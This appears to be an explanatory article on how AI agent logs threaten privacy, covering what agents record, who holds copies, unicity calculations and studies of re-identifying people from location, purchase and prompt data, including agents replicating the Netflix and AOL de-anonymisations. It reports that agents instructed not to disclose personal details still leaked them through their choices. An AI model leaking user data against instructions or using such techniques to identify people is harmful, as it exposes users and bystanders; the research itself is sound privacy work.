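# Logs of AI agents as a surveillance risk

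## What an AI agent records about its user

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task for a person in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. A chatbot can answer a question about trains, while an agent can look up the timetable, pick a train, fill in the passenger's details and buy the ticket. An agent is built around a large language model, a program that produces text, and ordinary software runs whatever tools the model's output calls for. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an industry standard for logging software, states that, to become an agent, a model needs access to external tools and the ability to plan and execute a task in a self-directed way.

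Products of this kind are sold to the public. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that runs a browser on a computer in the cloud, opens websites where the user has an account, and keeps working after the user closes the laptop. OpenAI suggests using it to track a package from details in a connected email account, prepare a booking at a motor vehicle office, or sign in to a utility account and compare plans. It is designed to stop for the user's approval before confirming a booking or making a payment.

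An agent log is the stored record of an agent's work: instructions, model outputs, tool calls, results, screenshots, times and account identifiers. Companies keep these logs for ordinary reasons, such as finding faults, letting users return to unfinished tasks and detecting misuse. Much of the content is data exhaust, meaning data created as a by-product of using a service. Because agents work on people's private affairs, this by-product amounts to a description of the user's life. How dangerous that description is depends on what it contains, who holds it and what else the holder knows.

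Research on agent logs is new. Most experiments so far use made-up users, and much of what people say about the logs is inferred from older work on location records and chatbot conversations.

### One task, step by step

Ruth Calder, an invented user, lives in Providence, Rhode Island, and pays for an agent that can use her calendar, email and a browser. One Tuesday morning she asks it for a train to Boston on Thursday that will get her there in time for her appointment.

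Calder's instruction is the first record, and other data comes with it. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), when someone uses its services, the company collects their internet address, browser type, the date and time, the device's name and identifiers, and a general location worked out from the internet address. The user's account also includes a name, contact details, a date of birth and payment information. If Calder's provider works the same way, it can link her request to a person, a device and a city before the agent has done anything.

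The software then assembles the context, which is the full text that goes to the model. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), Calder's request, the earlier conversation and any facts stored from previous sessions. TRACE, the research tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), logs the entire context before every call to the model. It also logs every tool call and every change to the agent's memory or the files in its workspace. Commercial services could keep as much, though they do not necessarily do so.

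In this case, the model next outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with stated inputs, called arguments. In an example from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with the argument "Paris", and the tool returns rain and a temperature. The log can include all of this, although the standard makes recording message content optional.

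*How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool-call trace as an ordered list of calls, T = (c₁, …, cₙ). Each call has four parts, cᵢ = (eᵢ, tᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ): the server that received the call, the tool and its description, the arguments, and the result. In Calder's case, e is the calendar service, t is the event search, a is the current week, and r is the fourteen events the calendar returned. The agent needed the time of only one appointment, but all fourteen events are now in the log.

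To buy the ticket, the agent opens the rail company's website and takes screenshots to find the buttons. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns users of the company's browser agent that anything visible in a tab where the agent is working becomes part of the conversation. If the rail site displays Calder's past trips beside the payment form, the screenshot includes them. An automated safety check can also examine the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a second copy in its record of the check. Passwords can be an exception. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types them into a separate form, and the model does not receive them and the company does not store them, but the browser stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires.

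When Calder approves the purchase, the log records her approval, the time and the confirmation page. The agent may also save facts about her to its memory, which it keeps from one session to the next. It might save, for instance, that she has medical appointments in Boston.

Users cannot easily check what an agent has stored about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) gave five commercial agents made-up personal details over about 3,800 sessions, then questioned the agents to find out what they had stored. The details were unusual enough that a correct answer was unlikely to be a guess. The agents had stored facts about health, family and demographics, among others. The memory that users can view contained on average about 20% less than the questioning revealed.

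### Who holds a copy

The AI provider, the company that runs the model, is the hardest party to keep from seeing a user's data. Yang, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptPET* that a browser's maker normally has no part in what a user does on a web page. A model, however, can give a useful answer only if the provider receives the request in readable form. Some business customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering, but consumer products usually store them. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, about a product the company has since withdrawn, states that chats, browsing history and screenshots stayed in the account until the user deleted them, and that deletion from the company's systems could then take up to 90 days. A limited number of staff and contractors could open this material to investigate abuse, answer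 support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve the models.

The company that offers an agent may not be the one that provides the underlying model. If a travel agency builds an agent on another company's model, both businesses may hold records of the same booking. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) treat the provider of a model and the "deployer" who puts it into a service as separate parties with separate duties. They list prompts, uploaded files, retrieved content, usage logs and telemetry (automatic reports on how the software is running) as the data of a working system, and note that such data often link directly to identifiable users.

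An employer can also obtain records of a user's activity when the account belongs to the workplace. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a service that gives organisations transcripts from these two agents. Each session record combines prompts, responses and the content of tool calls with a verified user ID, an email address and timestamps. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* gives a default retention period of six years for the organisation's own transcripts from a related research product. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a live export of events, which an administrator must set up. The export always includes the user's email address and may include file paths and command arguments.

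Employers do not always get the full record. The compliance records for OpenAI's withdrawn agent included the conversation but not individual actions, such as use of the virtual computer and requests to apps. For current products, OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* says that an administrator of a small-business workspace does not automatically gain access to members' private conversations, but an authorised administrator at a larger organisation may be able to see requests sent to apps and the responses.

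Tool and website operators hold the data that passes through their own systems. According to OpenAI, a connected app may receive relevant conversation content, stored memories, the user's internet address and an approximate location. Duan and colleagues tested how much a language model could infer from such partial records. They created 1,000 synthetic users, had an agent perform four tasks for each with real tools, and asked the model to fill in 17 facts about every user, such as citizenship and religion. The model guessed 17.97% correctly with no trace, 24.24% with the calls that a single server had received, 26.25% with the trace of a whole task, and 32.77% with four linked tasks. It recovered exact identifiers in only 35 of 16,000 attempts, and nearly all of those were names. A platform that can link tasks can therefore infer more than a single tool operator, but the gains are modest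 and come from synthetic users, whose tasks may be tidier or more mundane than those of real people.

A website can also learn about a user from what an agent chooses. In *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), agents read a private fact on one site, such as the user's trade union, and then completed a task on a second site that offered an option matching that fact and a neutral one. Although the agents were told not to disclose personal details, they picked the matching option in 61.1% of sessions, and the second site's access log recorded the choice. The test pages always offered a revealing option, so the figure does not measure how often this happens in ordinary browsing.

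Finally, the user's own device may hold the record. Anthropic's *Data storage and retention* describes an add-in for Microsoft's office programs that keeps its chat history on the device, with no copy at Anthropic, though the text of each request must still reach a model.

### How it differs from a search history or a chat

A search history shows what people looked up, including many things they never do. Yang and colleagues argue that open-ended conversation with a chatbot draws out details of health, work, money and relationships that people would not put in a search box. Even so, a plain chat contains mainly what the user chose to type or upload.

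An agent gathers information itself from the emails, calendars and chat histories that users let it access, although any one task needs only part of them. *SPILLage* (2026) bases its test of oversharing by web agents on this mismatch. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists the same problem among the new risks in its Tech Futures report on agentic AI, along with the concentration of personal information that a personal assistant requires. Some of that information belongs to other people, such as the relatives, colleagues and doctors who write to the user. They never agreed to use an agent and may not know that one is reading their messages.

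An agent log also records completed acts. A message to an employment lawyer, with a time and a recipient, is much stronger evidence than a search for one, which the user may have made out of curiosity or to help a friend. However, *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that a tool history may show a sent message without showing which request from the user authorised the recipient. The time of a step also does not prove that the user was awake, because a cloud agent can work while its user sleeps. The departure time on a train ticket is more informative about the user than the time the agent bought it.

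When OpenAI launched an agent that it has since withdrawn, the campaigning charity Privacy International published *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*. It warned that such tools would generate new datasets about their users, reach and share personal data at unprecedented levels, and store it beyond the user's control. OpenAI had promised users that "you're always in control". The charity asked what that control covered: which permissions the email and calendar connections needed, what other data the agent processed along the way, and what happened to information about the user's family or employer. It acknowledged that users could delete browsing data, sign out of sites and type sensitive details without the agent recording them, but objected that the company left the trade-off to the user. It also expected governments to take an interest in the stored data.

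Privacy International relied on OpenAI's announcement and measured nothing, but OpenAI's documents support its claims about storage. The withdrawn agent kept screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted them. Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT today does not delete the chats, files and memories that already contain the app's data. A user who revokes access to an inbox may reasonably assume that ChatGPT no longer has the messages, but copies are still in old conversations.

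### One day in a log

The train ticket was one of several errands that Ruth Calder gave her agent that Tuesday. The table reduces the day to eight entries. A real log would hold many more lines, including the full text of pages and messages.

| Time | What the agent did | What the entry reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| 07:04 | Ordered a refill of lamotrigine, for collection at a pharmacy on Hope Street at 17:45 | She takes a drug that doctors prescribe for epilepsy and for bipolar disorder |
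| 07:31 | Read the week's calendar: fourteen events, including "Neurology, Boston, Thu 10:15" | Her plans for the week and the people she will meet |
| 07:36 | Bought a return ticket to Boston, leaving Providence on Thursday at 08:05 and Boston at 15:40 | She will be out of town on Thursday |
| 10:22 | Searched her email for her employer's letters about sick leave and opened 23 messages | Where she works, and that she has been ill |
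| 12:14 | Sent four of the letters to an employment lawyer and asked for a first meeting | She wants legal advice about her job |
| 12:40 | Ordered groceries for delivery to her home between 19:00 and 20:00 | Her address, her diet and roughly how many people she feeds |
| 16:55 | Wrote to an elementary school that her sister would collect her son on Thursday | She has a young son, and which school he attends |
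| 21:48 | Answered her question whether a company can fire someone who had a seizure at work | Very little; a student might ask the same |

Together the entries reveal much more. The drug alone suggests two likely diagnoses, and the neurology appointment points to epilepsy. The late-evening question then seems to be about herself. Given the sick-leave letters and the lawyer, the most likely explanation is that Calder had a seizure at work, fears losing her job and is preparing a case against her employer, whose name is in the log. She never told the agent any of this explicitly. The train ticket also fits this explanation, since many people have to stop driving for a time after a seizure.

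Some of these inferences could be wrong, since neurologists treat many conditions and Calder might have asked the last question for a colleague. Someone who read the log could still act on a wrong inference.

The log also shows when Calder planned to be at the pharmacy, at home, at the railway station and at a clinic. In the best-known study of location data, four pairs of place and time were enough to single out most people, although those came from phone network records of where phones had been.

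### Names, codes and outside knowledge

One precaution is pseudonymisation, which replaces names and identifiers with codes but still keeps each person's records distinguishable from other people's. If every line of Calder's log carries "user 7F31" instead of her name and account number, a reader can still follow one person from the pharmacy to the lawyer. The text of the messages may also still contain her address and her son's school. Anonymisation is a much stronger claim, because it means changing the data so that nobody can reasonably identify a person from it by any likely means.

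In practice, the two are often separated by auxiliary information, meaning anything someone already knows about a person from elsewhere and can match against a log. Calder's manager knows which employee asked for Thursday off, and another parent at the school knows whose aunt came to the gate. Either of them could identify user 7F31 from a single line and then link the other seven lines to the same person.

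*Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on traces from automated workflows that process synthetic customers' records. When the researchers replaced identifiers with consistent pseudonyms, their name-matching attacks identified nobody in 240 runs. But the traces still showed how many rows of data each run had selected, and an attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs. In one version of the export, deleting a few counters stopped this attack. The test concerned business records rather than private lives, but a grocery order of unusual size could identify someone in the same way.

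The danger to Calder also depends on who is watching. A state can compel a company to hand over records and can use them to prosecute people. The company that runs the agent already holds the log and is tempted to reuse its contents for profit. OpenAI, for example, personalises advertising for people on its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings, though those plans do not include the cloud browser.

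Calder uses a personal account, but on a workplace account with full transcripts, an administrator might be able to read her message to the lawyer about her employer, which has power over her through her job. A thief, perhaps with only a stolen password, could use her address, the hours when she will be in Boston, and a diagnosis she might pay to keep quiet, and might also find the agent's browser still signed in to her accounts. Better login security would help against the thief but not against the administrator, whose access is authorized.

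## How few points single a person out

A log can identify someone even without a name. If Ruth Calder is the only person who took that train, wrote to that school and ordered groceries for that evening, anyone who knows those three facts can pick her record out of millions. Researchers use the term unicity for the share of people in a dataset whose record is the only one matching p points chosen at random from that record. A point is one fact, such as a place and an hour. Unicity is written u_p, so u₄ = 0.95 means that four random points single out 95% of the people.

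### The calculation by hand

The calculation starts with one person's record. Draw p points from it at random, then search the whole dataset for records that contain all of them. The person's own record always matches. If no other record does, the person counts as unique. After repeating this for everyone, take the share of people who came out unique:

u_p = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[mᵢ = 1]

Here N is the number of people and mᵢ is the number of records that contain the points drawn for person i. The term 1[mᵢ = 1] equals 1 when exactly one record matches and 0 otherwise.

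Suppose that five people each use an agent three times a day, and that the log keeps only the hour and the service.

| User | 08:00 | 12:00 | 18:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | email | groceries | pharmacy |
| B | email | groceries | restaurant |
| C | email | bank | pharmacy |
| D | rail | groceries | pharmacy |
| E | rail | bank | restaurant |

An outsider who knows only one point cannot single anyone out. Three users opened email at 08:00 and two used the rail service, and the other two columns also split three to two. Every point matches at least two people, so u₁ = 0.

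Two known points are much more revealing than one. Each user has three possible pairs, which makes 15 equally likely draws. None of A's pairs is unique, because B shares the email and the groceries, C shares the email and the pharmacy, and D shares the groceries and the pharmacy. Two of B's pairs are unique, because nobody else combined the restaurant with email or with groceries. C and D also have two unique pairs each, and all three of E's are unique. So 9 of the 15 draws single out one user, and u₂ = 0.6. With all three points, everyone is unique, including A, who has the most ordinary habits and is the only user that no pair can identify.

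Removing detail makes people harder to tell apart. If the log recorded both the pharmacy and the restaurant as "shop", everyone would have the same 18:00 entry. Only 3 of the 15 draws would then succeed, so u₂ would fall to 0.2.

Unicity assumes that the person is in the dataset. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (2017) points out that matching two separate datasets is harder, because most records in one are likely to have no counterpart in the other. Putting a name to a unique record also takes further work.

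### Four places and times

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) studied 15 months of mobile phone data for 1.5 million people, with each person's location given to the hour and the nearest antenna. Four random points were enough to single out 95% of them.

Rough arithmetic shows why so few points are enough. Suppose each point, a place and an hour, fits one person in a thousand. In a population of a million, one point leaves about 1,000 candidates, and a second, unrelated point leaves about one. Real points are often related, since people who live in the same suburb may work in the same city centre, so singling someone out takes a few more.

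An outsider can learn such points without special access, for example from geotagged posts, online check-ins or seeing someone make a call (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021, *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*).

An obvious remedy is to blur the data. When de Montjoye and colleagues made the places and times coarser, uniqueness fell, but slowly. They fitted a formula that depends on the resolution of the data and on how much the outsider knows, and they summarise it as a decline by approximately the 1/10 power of the resolution. Read as a simple proportion, the rule is

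u(k) ≈ u(1) × k^(−1/10)

where k is how many times coarser the data become. For k = 10 the multiplier is about 0.79, so 95% would drop to about 75%. To halve uniqueness, k would have to be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. These numbers illustrate the rule and are not measurements, but they show why the researchers concluded that even coarse datasets provide little anonymity.

*How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) found the same pattern in a different dataset, a city-scale one covering 100,000 people in Japan. One point singled out about 13% of them, two points about 97%, and three points nearly everyone.

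### Whether a bigger crowd hides people

A dataset of 1.5 million people is small compared with a national phone network. Someone who is unique among a million people might match several others among 20 million, and some researchers have argued that the high figures are an artefact of small datasets. In 2015, the privacy researcher Khaled El Emam used a study of card payments to estimate that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million.

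Farzanehfar and colleagues examined how he arrived at that figure. His method treats everyone in the full population as either unique or the owner of exactly one double. Let α be the unique share, and take a sample containing a fraction f of the population. Someone with a double looks unique in the sample unless the double is there too, which happens with probability f. The share of the sample that looks unique is therefore

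s = 1 − (1 − α)f, which gives α = 1 − (1 − s)/f.

The method was tested on three months of phone records for a million people. In a sample of 200,000, two points singled out 86% of people. With s = 0.86 and f = 0.2, the method predicts α = 1 − 0.14/0.2 = 0.3 for the full million, but the true value was about 0.7.

The method goes wrong because it assumes that everyone has at most one double. A person with a hundred doubles would almost certainly have one in the sample and so already count as non-unique there, while a person with a single double usually would not. The assumption therefore maximizes the number of people who look unique in the sample but have a double outside it. Farzanehfar and colleagues prove that the method always returns the lowest uniqueness that the sample allows.

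In the study's own data, the share of people who could be singled out fell slowly as the number of people in the dataset grew. Three points singled out 98% of people among 100,000 and 93% among a million. Four points still singled out 98% of people among a million.

To go beyond a million people, the researchers simulated a larger population. Each simulated person had ten connected antennas and a certain number of phone records. Each record had a time that followed the weekly rhythm of phone use and was assigned to one of the ten antennas, a few of which handled most of the records. For populations of up to a million, the simulated results closely matched the real data.

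The researchers also derived a lower bound that does not depend on the simulation. They proved that uniqueness falls ever more slowly as a dataset grows, so a straight line continuing the slope near one million people must stay below the true curve. The proof assumes that all trajectories are independent and come from the same distribution. Couples who travel together violate the independence assumption, although the researchers expect such links to be negligible in a large dataset.

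| | 1 million people (measured) | 20 million people | 60 million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four points, estimate | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| Four points, lower bound | – | 73% | 22% |
| Five points, lower bound | – | 90% | 87% |

The simulation probably overestimates uniqueness slightly, because its estimate for 20 million people is a little higher than the measurement at one million, and uniqueness should fall as the population grows. The five-point bounds also do not seem to lie on one straight line, because a line that had already dropped to 90% at 20 million should be well below 87% at 60 million. The four-point bounds are consistent with each other.

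The 93% is therefore an estimate from a model, and only the 22% has been proved. Even 22% is far above the 5% re-identification risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as acceptable.

The researchers also checked how much the simulation depends on its inputs. They ran 63 versions for 20 million people, varying how many records people have and how unevenly they spread their time over places. When an outsider knew four points about a person, uniqueness averaged 88% and never fell below 43%. With two points, it averaged 31% and fell as low as 7%.

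In another check that bears directly on agent logs, the researchers shuffled each person's times and places separately, so that a lunchtime visit to the office might move to midnight. Uniqueness hardly changed. People seem to stand out less because of their daily routines than because places and times can combine in an enormous number of ways. The researchers expect uniqueness to fall slowly in other kinds of data with many possible combinations, but they tested only location data.

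### From unique records to correct guesses

Unicity ignores lucky guesses. If two people match the known facts, neither is unique, yet someone who picks one at random will be right half the time. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, use a measure that counts such guesses. Correctness, written κ, is the share of people an identification method names correctly among n candidates. When the known facts match exactly,

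κ = (1/n) Σᵢ 1/gᵢ

where gᵢ is the number of people, including person i, who fit the facts known about person i. In the table of five users, an outsider who knows only what each person did at 08:00 faces a group of three and a group of two. So κ = (3 × 1/3 + 2 × 1/2)/5 = 0.4, even though nobody is unique.

Identification becomes less accurate as the number of candidates grows, and researchers usually test on far fewer people than a real service has. A scaling law by Rocher and colleagues uses small tests to forecast accuracy in a large population. Its two parameters are entropy, which measures how varied people's patterns are, and tail complexity, which measures how much of that variety lies in rare patterns. In their example, a method that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 candidates and 80% among 1,000 is forecast to identify about 21% among 10,000.

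A simplified case shows how a method can fail so suddenly. Imagine that K patterns exist, all equally common. The expected correctness is then

κ(n) = (K/n) × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

With K = 2,150, this comes to 0.98 for 100 people, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.21 for 10,000. When there are far more people than patterns, most people must share a pattern with someone else.

According to a popular rule, 33 bits of information identify anyone on Earth, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The rule assumes that all patterns are equally common, which is seldom true of real ones. Rocher and colleagues calculate that with 40 bits, the share of people correctly identified in the world's population could be 99% or as low as 45%, depending on the tail of the distribution, where the rare patterns are.

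The forecasts for a population ten times larger than the one tested were typically off by 3.6 percentage points for data made up of sets of points, such as shopping baskets or installed apps, and by 10.2 percentage points for machine-learning methods that match noisy data, such as faces or writing.

How well identification works at scale depends heavily on the kind of data. Rocher and colleagues note that some techniques, including those based on location traces, have proved effective in large populations, while techniques based on writing style or app use have not. One writing-style method, tested on 500 authors, does well in small groups but quickly loses accuracy beyond 100 to 1,000 people. They therefore expect that among all of a country's internet users, it would identify only a few outliers with unusual styles or topics.

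An agent log contains all these kinds of data. Bookings and deliveries give places and times, the user's instructions are samples of writing, and the list of tools resembles a list of apps. The location results alone don't establish how few points from such a mixture would single out one user among millions.

### Payments, apps and groceries

Card payment records resemble logs of an agent's work more than phone antenna records do. The survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019) reports that four random points from payment records single out 90% of people. Women were 1.2 times as prone to being unique as men, and people with high incomes 1.7 times as prone as those with low incomes. The original card study suggests that this may be because these groups visited a wider variety of shops. By the same reasoning, a user who gives an agent many different errands would stand out more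 than one who has it order the same lunch every day.

The set of apps a person uses resembles an agent's list of tools. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage* covers 3.5 million people in 33 countries over a year. For each month, the researchers recorded which of 1.1 million apps each person had used, excluding those that came with the phone. People kept trying new apps and dropping old ones, so their sets changed slowly. An agent user may have far fewer tools to choose from, so many more people would probably share the same set.

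Rocher and colleagues note that researchers have used browsing histories to identify people, but their own forecast concerns browser fingerprints, which consist of technical details such as the time zone, screen size and installed fonts. They estimate that a simple fingerprint would correctly identify 75% of 4 billion devices. That estimate is of little use for judging a cloud agent's log, because the agent's browser runs on the provider's computers and may have the same settings for many users.

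All of these measurements are limited by the assumption that the outsider knows some of the events in the dataset. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, dropped this assumption. They took five weeks of a person's phone locations and searched for the same person in a dataset covering the ten weeks before, so no event appeared in both. Their program compared habits, such as which places a person often visits. It found the right person among 500,000 people 79% of the time and included them in its top ten candidates 93% of the time.

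People's habits change slowly, and each additional week between the two periods reduced accuracy by an average of 0.93 percentage points. Blurring the locations also gave little protection. Accuracy was still 71% after the researchers moved every location by a random distance averaging 600 metres.

They then repeated the test on online grocery orders from 85,000 customers and found the right person 65% of the time. Customers placed an average of about one order every two weeks, while the location data had about 50 phone records per person each week. This is probably the most relevant result for agents, since people delegate errands like ordering groceries. Someone who had once seen a few months of a customer's orders could recognise that customer in later records without knowing any of the later purchases. The dataset included only people with at least ten orders in a year, so occasional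 customers may be safer.

### Which log entries work like locations

A person's location at a given time singles them out because few others share it and because an outsider can learn it. The same two tests apply to the entries in an agent log.

Several kinds of log entry meet both conditions. The train ticket, pharmacy collection and clinic appointment in Calder's log each record a place and a time. A grocery delivery reveals more, because the address alone narrows the search to one household. Neighbours, colleagues and fellow passengers can learn such facts without seeing the log.

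Some log entries are too common to help identify anyone. If a tenth of a service's 100 million users have their agent check email between seven and eight in the morning, knowing that someone did so leaves 10 million candidates. A booking on a particular train with 300 passengers narrows the candidates to at most 300, and a pharmacy collection on the same day would probably narrow them to one. A question about employment law falls between these extremes, since many people ask similar things but seldom in the same words.

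Exact timestamps make almost every log entry unique, because two users rarely call the same tool with the same request in the same second. This uniqueness helps identify a user only if the reader of the log knows to the second when the agent acted. A neighbour doesn't know this, but the operator of a website the agent visited can find it in the site's own log.

Agent logs are also sparser than phone records. A person's phone may produce dozens of location records a week, while an agent may handle only a few errands. When everyone's record has fewer entries, fewer other people will match any given entry, which raises unicity. But a fact the outsider knows is also less likely to be in the log. Unicity does not measure this, because its points are always drawn from the record itself.

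Duan and colleagues also tested which parts of a log matter by showing the model only parts of each synthetic user's trace. Given just the tools' names and descriptions and the order of the calls, the model got 14.53% of the facts right, which is worse than guessing without a trace. Adding the arguments raised the score to 27.71%, while adding the tools' results instead raised it to 24.54%. The model also did better when there was more activity, getting 20.87% right from one to five calls and 29.26% from 21 to 40.

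This supports distinguishing "used a pharmacy tool" from "ordered lamotrigine for collection on Hope Street". It does not establish whether a record is unique, because a record that reveals nothing about someone's religion or health can still match only that person. Counts alone can be enough, as the test by Xu and colleagues showed with row counts.

Part of what makes a log distinctive may come from the agent's model rather than the user. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) found that browser agents built on different models can be recognised by how they order their actions, call tools and move between pages. An agent's capability did not predict how recognisable it was. Two users with identical errands could therefore have different logs because their agents use different models. An outsider who knows only about the users' lives could not use that difference to identify them, so a measurement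 that attributed it to the users would overstate the risk.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to measure unicity for real agent logs. The closest work on agents is *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether an AI provider could recognise returning users who had hidden their identity. It used 3,989 sessions from 146 users of coding agents, keeping only what the users typed and removing file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names.

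The test treated the most recent quarter of the sessions as anonymous. A program searched earlier sessions from known users for similar text. About 30 people in the anonymous quarter had earlier sessions to match. When those earlier sessions were recent, the program correctly traced at least one anonymous session for 50–75% of these people, while wrongly matching no more than 10% of people who had no earlier sessions. Random guessing traced at most 5%.

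These are real agent users, but the result is not a unicity figure and may not apply to personal errands. Programmers often return to the same project for weeks, which makes their sessions easier for the program to match. A person also counts as traced after one correct match, even if all their other sessions stay anonymous. The researchers left out tool calls and results, the parts of a log that resemble location data, so the test does not show how well those parts identify a person.

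Evidence from chatbots is larger in scale but shows a weaker effect. Pham and colleagues ran the same test on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. When the program had 500 to 1,500 known users to find, it traced up to about 10% of them, compared with 1% or less by guessing.

In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) obtained a much higher figure from WildChat with an easier task. They picked 1,034 people with at least 20 prompts each and trained a program to identify which of them had written a given prompt. It was right 64.2% of the time, when chance would give about 0.1%. The accuracy of a simpler version based on word choice fell from 76.9% among 100 people to 62.3% among 1,034. That decline is gradual, but a thousand people is still a small test, and other researchers have seen writing style, among other kinds of data, fail to identify people in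 larger crowds.

Chat collections cannot easily supply the missing measurement. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled internet address, which several people may share and which may change over time. After removing addresses that looked like shared networks, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or about 1.4 each. At that average, at most about one address in eight can have four or more conversations, so most have too little history for a test that treats each conversation as a point. The people in *PromptPrint* were unusually heavy users. The 1,916 ChatGPT sessions in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) do not show which sessions belong to the same person, so nobody can calculate unicity from them.

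For now, the case for treating agent logs like location data rests on analogy, and the analogy is much stronger for some logs than for others. A log that keeps each tool call's full arguments contains places and times, as well as purchases like those that identified grocery customers. A handful of known errands would probably single out most of its users. A log reduced to tool names and hours is most like a record of app use, and a handful of known entries might or might not single out most of its users.

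### A measurement that would settle it

The study would need ordinary people who use agents for personal errands and agree to take part, perhaps 100,000 over three months. Because the logs are sensitive, the analysis should run where they are already stored and export only the totals.

Researchers would first have to decide what counts as a point. They could define it at several levels of detail, from the tool and hour, to the shop or place, to the full arguments. At each level they would calculate u₁ to u₅ for random groups of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 users, as Farzanehfar and colleagues did with phone records. By running the same errands several times on different models, they could find which details come from the software and leave them out.

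Random points are the standard choice but may not be realistic. A second calculation should use only facts that someone else could plausibly know, such as a delivery a neighbour saw or a meeting in a colleague's calendar. A third should test whether users' habits identify them from one month to the next, since the grocery results suggest that an outsider may not need any shared events.

With correctness measured at all three group sizes, the scaling law could forecast it for a million users, probably to within a few percentage points. If four errands still singled out nearly everyone at 100,000, and correctness was falling slowly, the comparison with location would hold. A steep fall between 10,000 and 100,000 would suggest that four errands are too few to single out most users of a large service. But Rocher and colleagues warn that even a correctness of 5% leaves some people identifiable,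 and in an agent log those would probably be people with a rare illness, an unusual job or a remote address.

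## How a record is tied to a name

A record can be unique and still have no name attached. If four errands match only user 7F31, an outsider knows the rest of that record belongs to whoever ran those errands. To learn who that is, the outsider needs another source that includes names, such as a staff calendar, a public directory or a social media page.

To match the record to such a source, someone has to pick out the telling details, find people in the source who might fit, and check that the best match isn't a coincidence. The check is difficult because public sources are incomplete. Even if only one parent at the school of Ruth Calder's son posted about a trip to Boston on Thursday, another parent may have made the same trip and posted nothing.

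The work needed to tie a record to a name used to protect people. An investigator had to understand the data, write a program suited to it and confirm possible matches by hand, which was seldom worthwhile for a stranger's records. Agents built on language models can now do much of this work.

### Film ratings and search histories

Two data releases in 2006 made the risk widely known. Netflix published subscribers' film ratings for a programming contest, with numbers in place of names. Two years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov described an algorithm that could find a subscriber's record from a few ratings and rough dates, which people might mention to a colleague or post on a film site. AOL published users' search histories, also under numbers, and reporters at The New York Times identified one user from her searches.

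*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* repeats both attacks with general-purpose agents. For the Netflix test, the researchers drew 1,000 subscribers at random and created notes on each like those an acquaintance might have. The notes contained two to eight ratings, about half of them off by one star, with dates shifted by up to three weeks. The agent received the notes, all 1,000 records and a general instruction to compare films, ratings and dates. It could write and run code but could not search the web. The researchers also ran the older algorithm on the same data, with two settings for how far dates could differ.

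| Ratings known | Older algorithm | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0–60.2% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5–91.8% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7–97.1% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3–98.8% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

With four or more ratings, the agents did about as well as the older algorithm, so the main change is that nobody had to design an algorithm. With only two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the algorithm, apparently because it used weak hints, such as how close the dates were, to choose between similar records. Claude 4.5 often did not narrow the candidates to one, and its results varied widely between the three samples of subscribers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones are more capable, although they may also refuse such requests more often.

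The test was easier than a real attack in one respect, because the right record was always among the 1,000. In a larger collection, more people would fit the same two ratings. A match produces only a subscriber number, so the attacker must already know whose ratings are in the notes. The match then gives the attacker the rest of that person's viewing history. Calder's manager would be in the same position with her log.

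For the AOL test, the researchers selected 40 long search histories with repeated searches for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests, after excluding people who had searched for their own names. An agent built on Google's Gemini read each history and, with no list of candidates, searched the web for someone who fitted it. In ten of the 40 cases, the agent named a specific person and the researchers could corroborate the name by hand from public evidence.

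Some of the ten had searched for their own business's web domain or licence, which also appeared in public registers. Others could be identified by their profession, local institutions and the places they went, taken together, or by the title of an unusual project. Once a history is linked to a name, so are its searches about illness, debt or a family crisis.

The researchers chose histories that were rich in clues, so ten out of 40 is not a general success rate. AOL never published the true names, so the ten identifications are well supported but unconfirmed. Still, an agent with a web browser can now do work that once required a newspaper's reporters.

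### Conversations with the names removed

Chatbots draw out personal details partly by asking questions. If someone mentions knee pain and the chatbot asks how the injury happened, the answer may include the sport, the place and the date.

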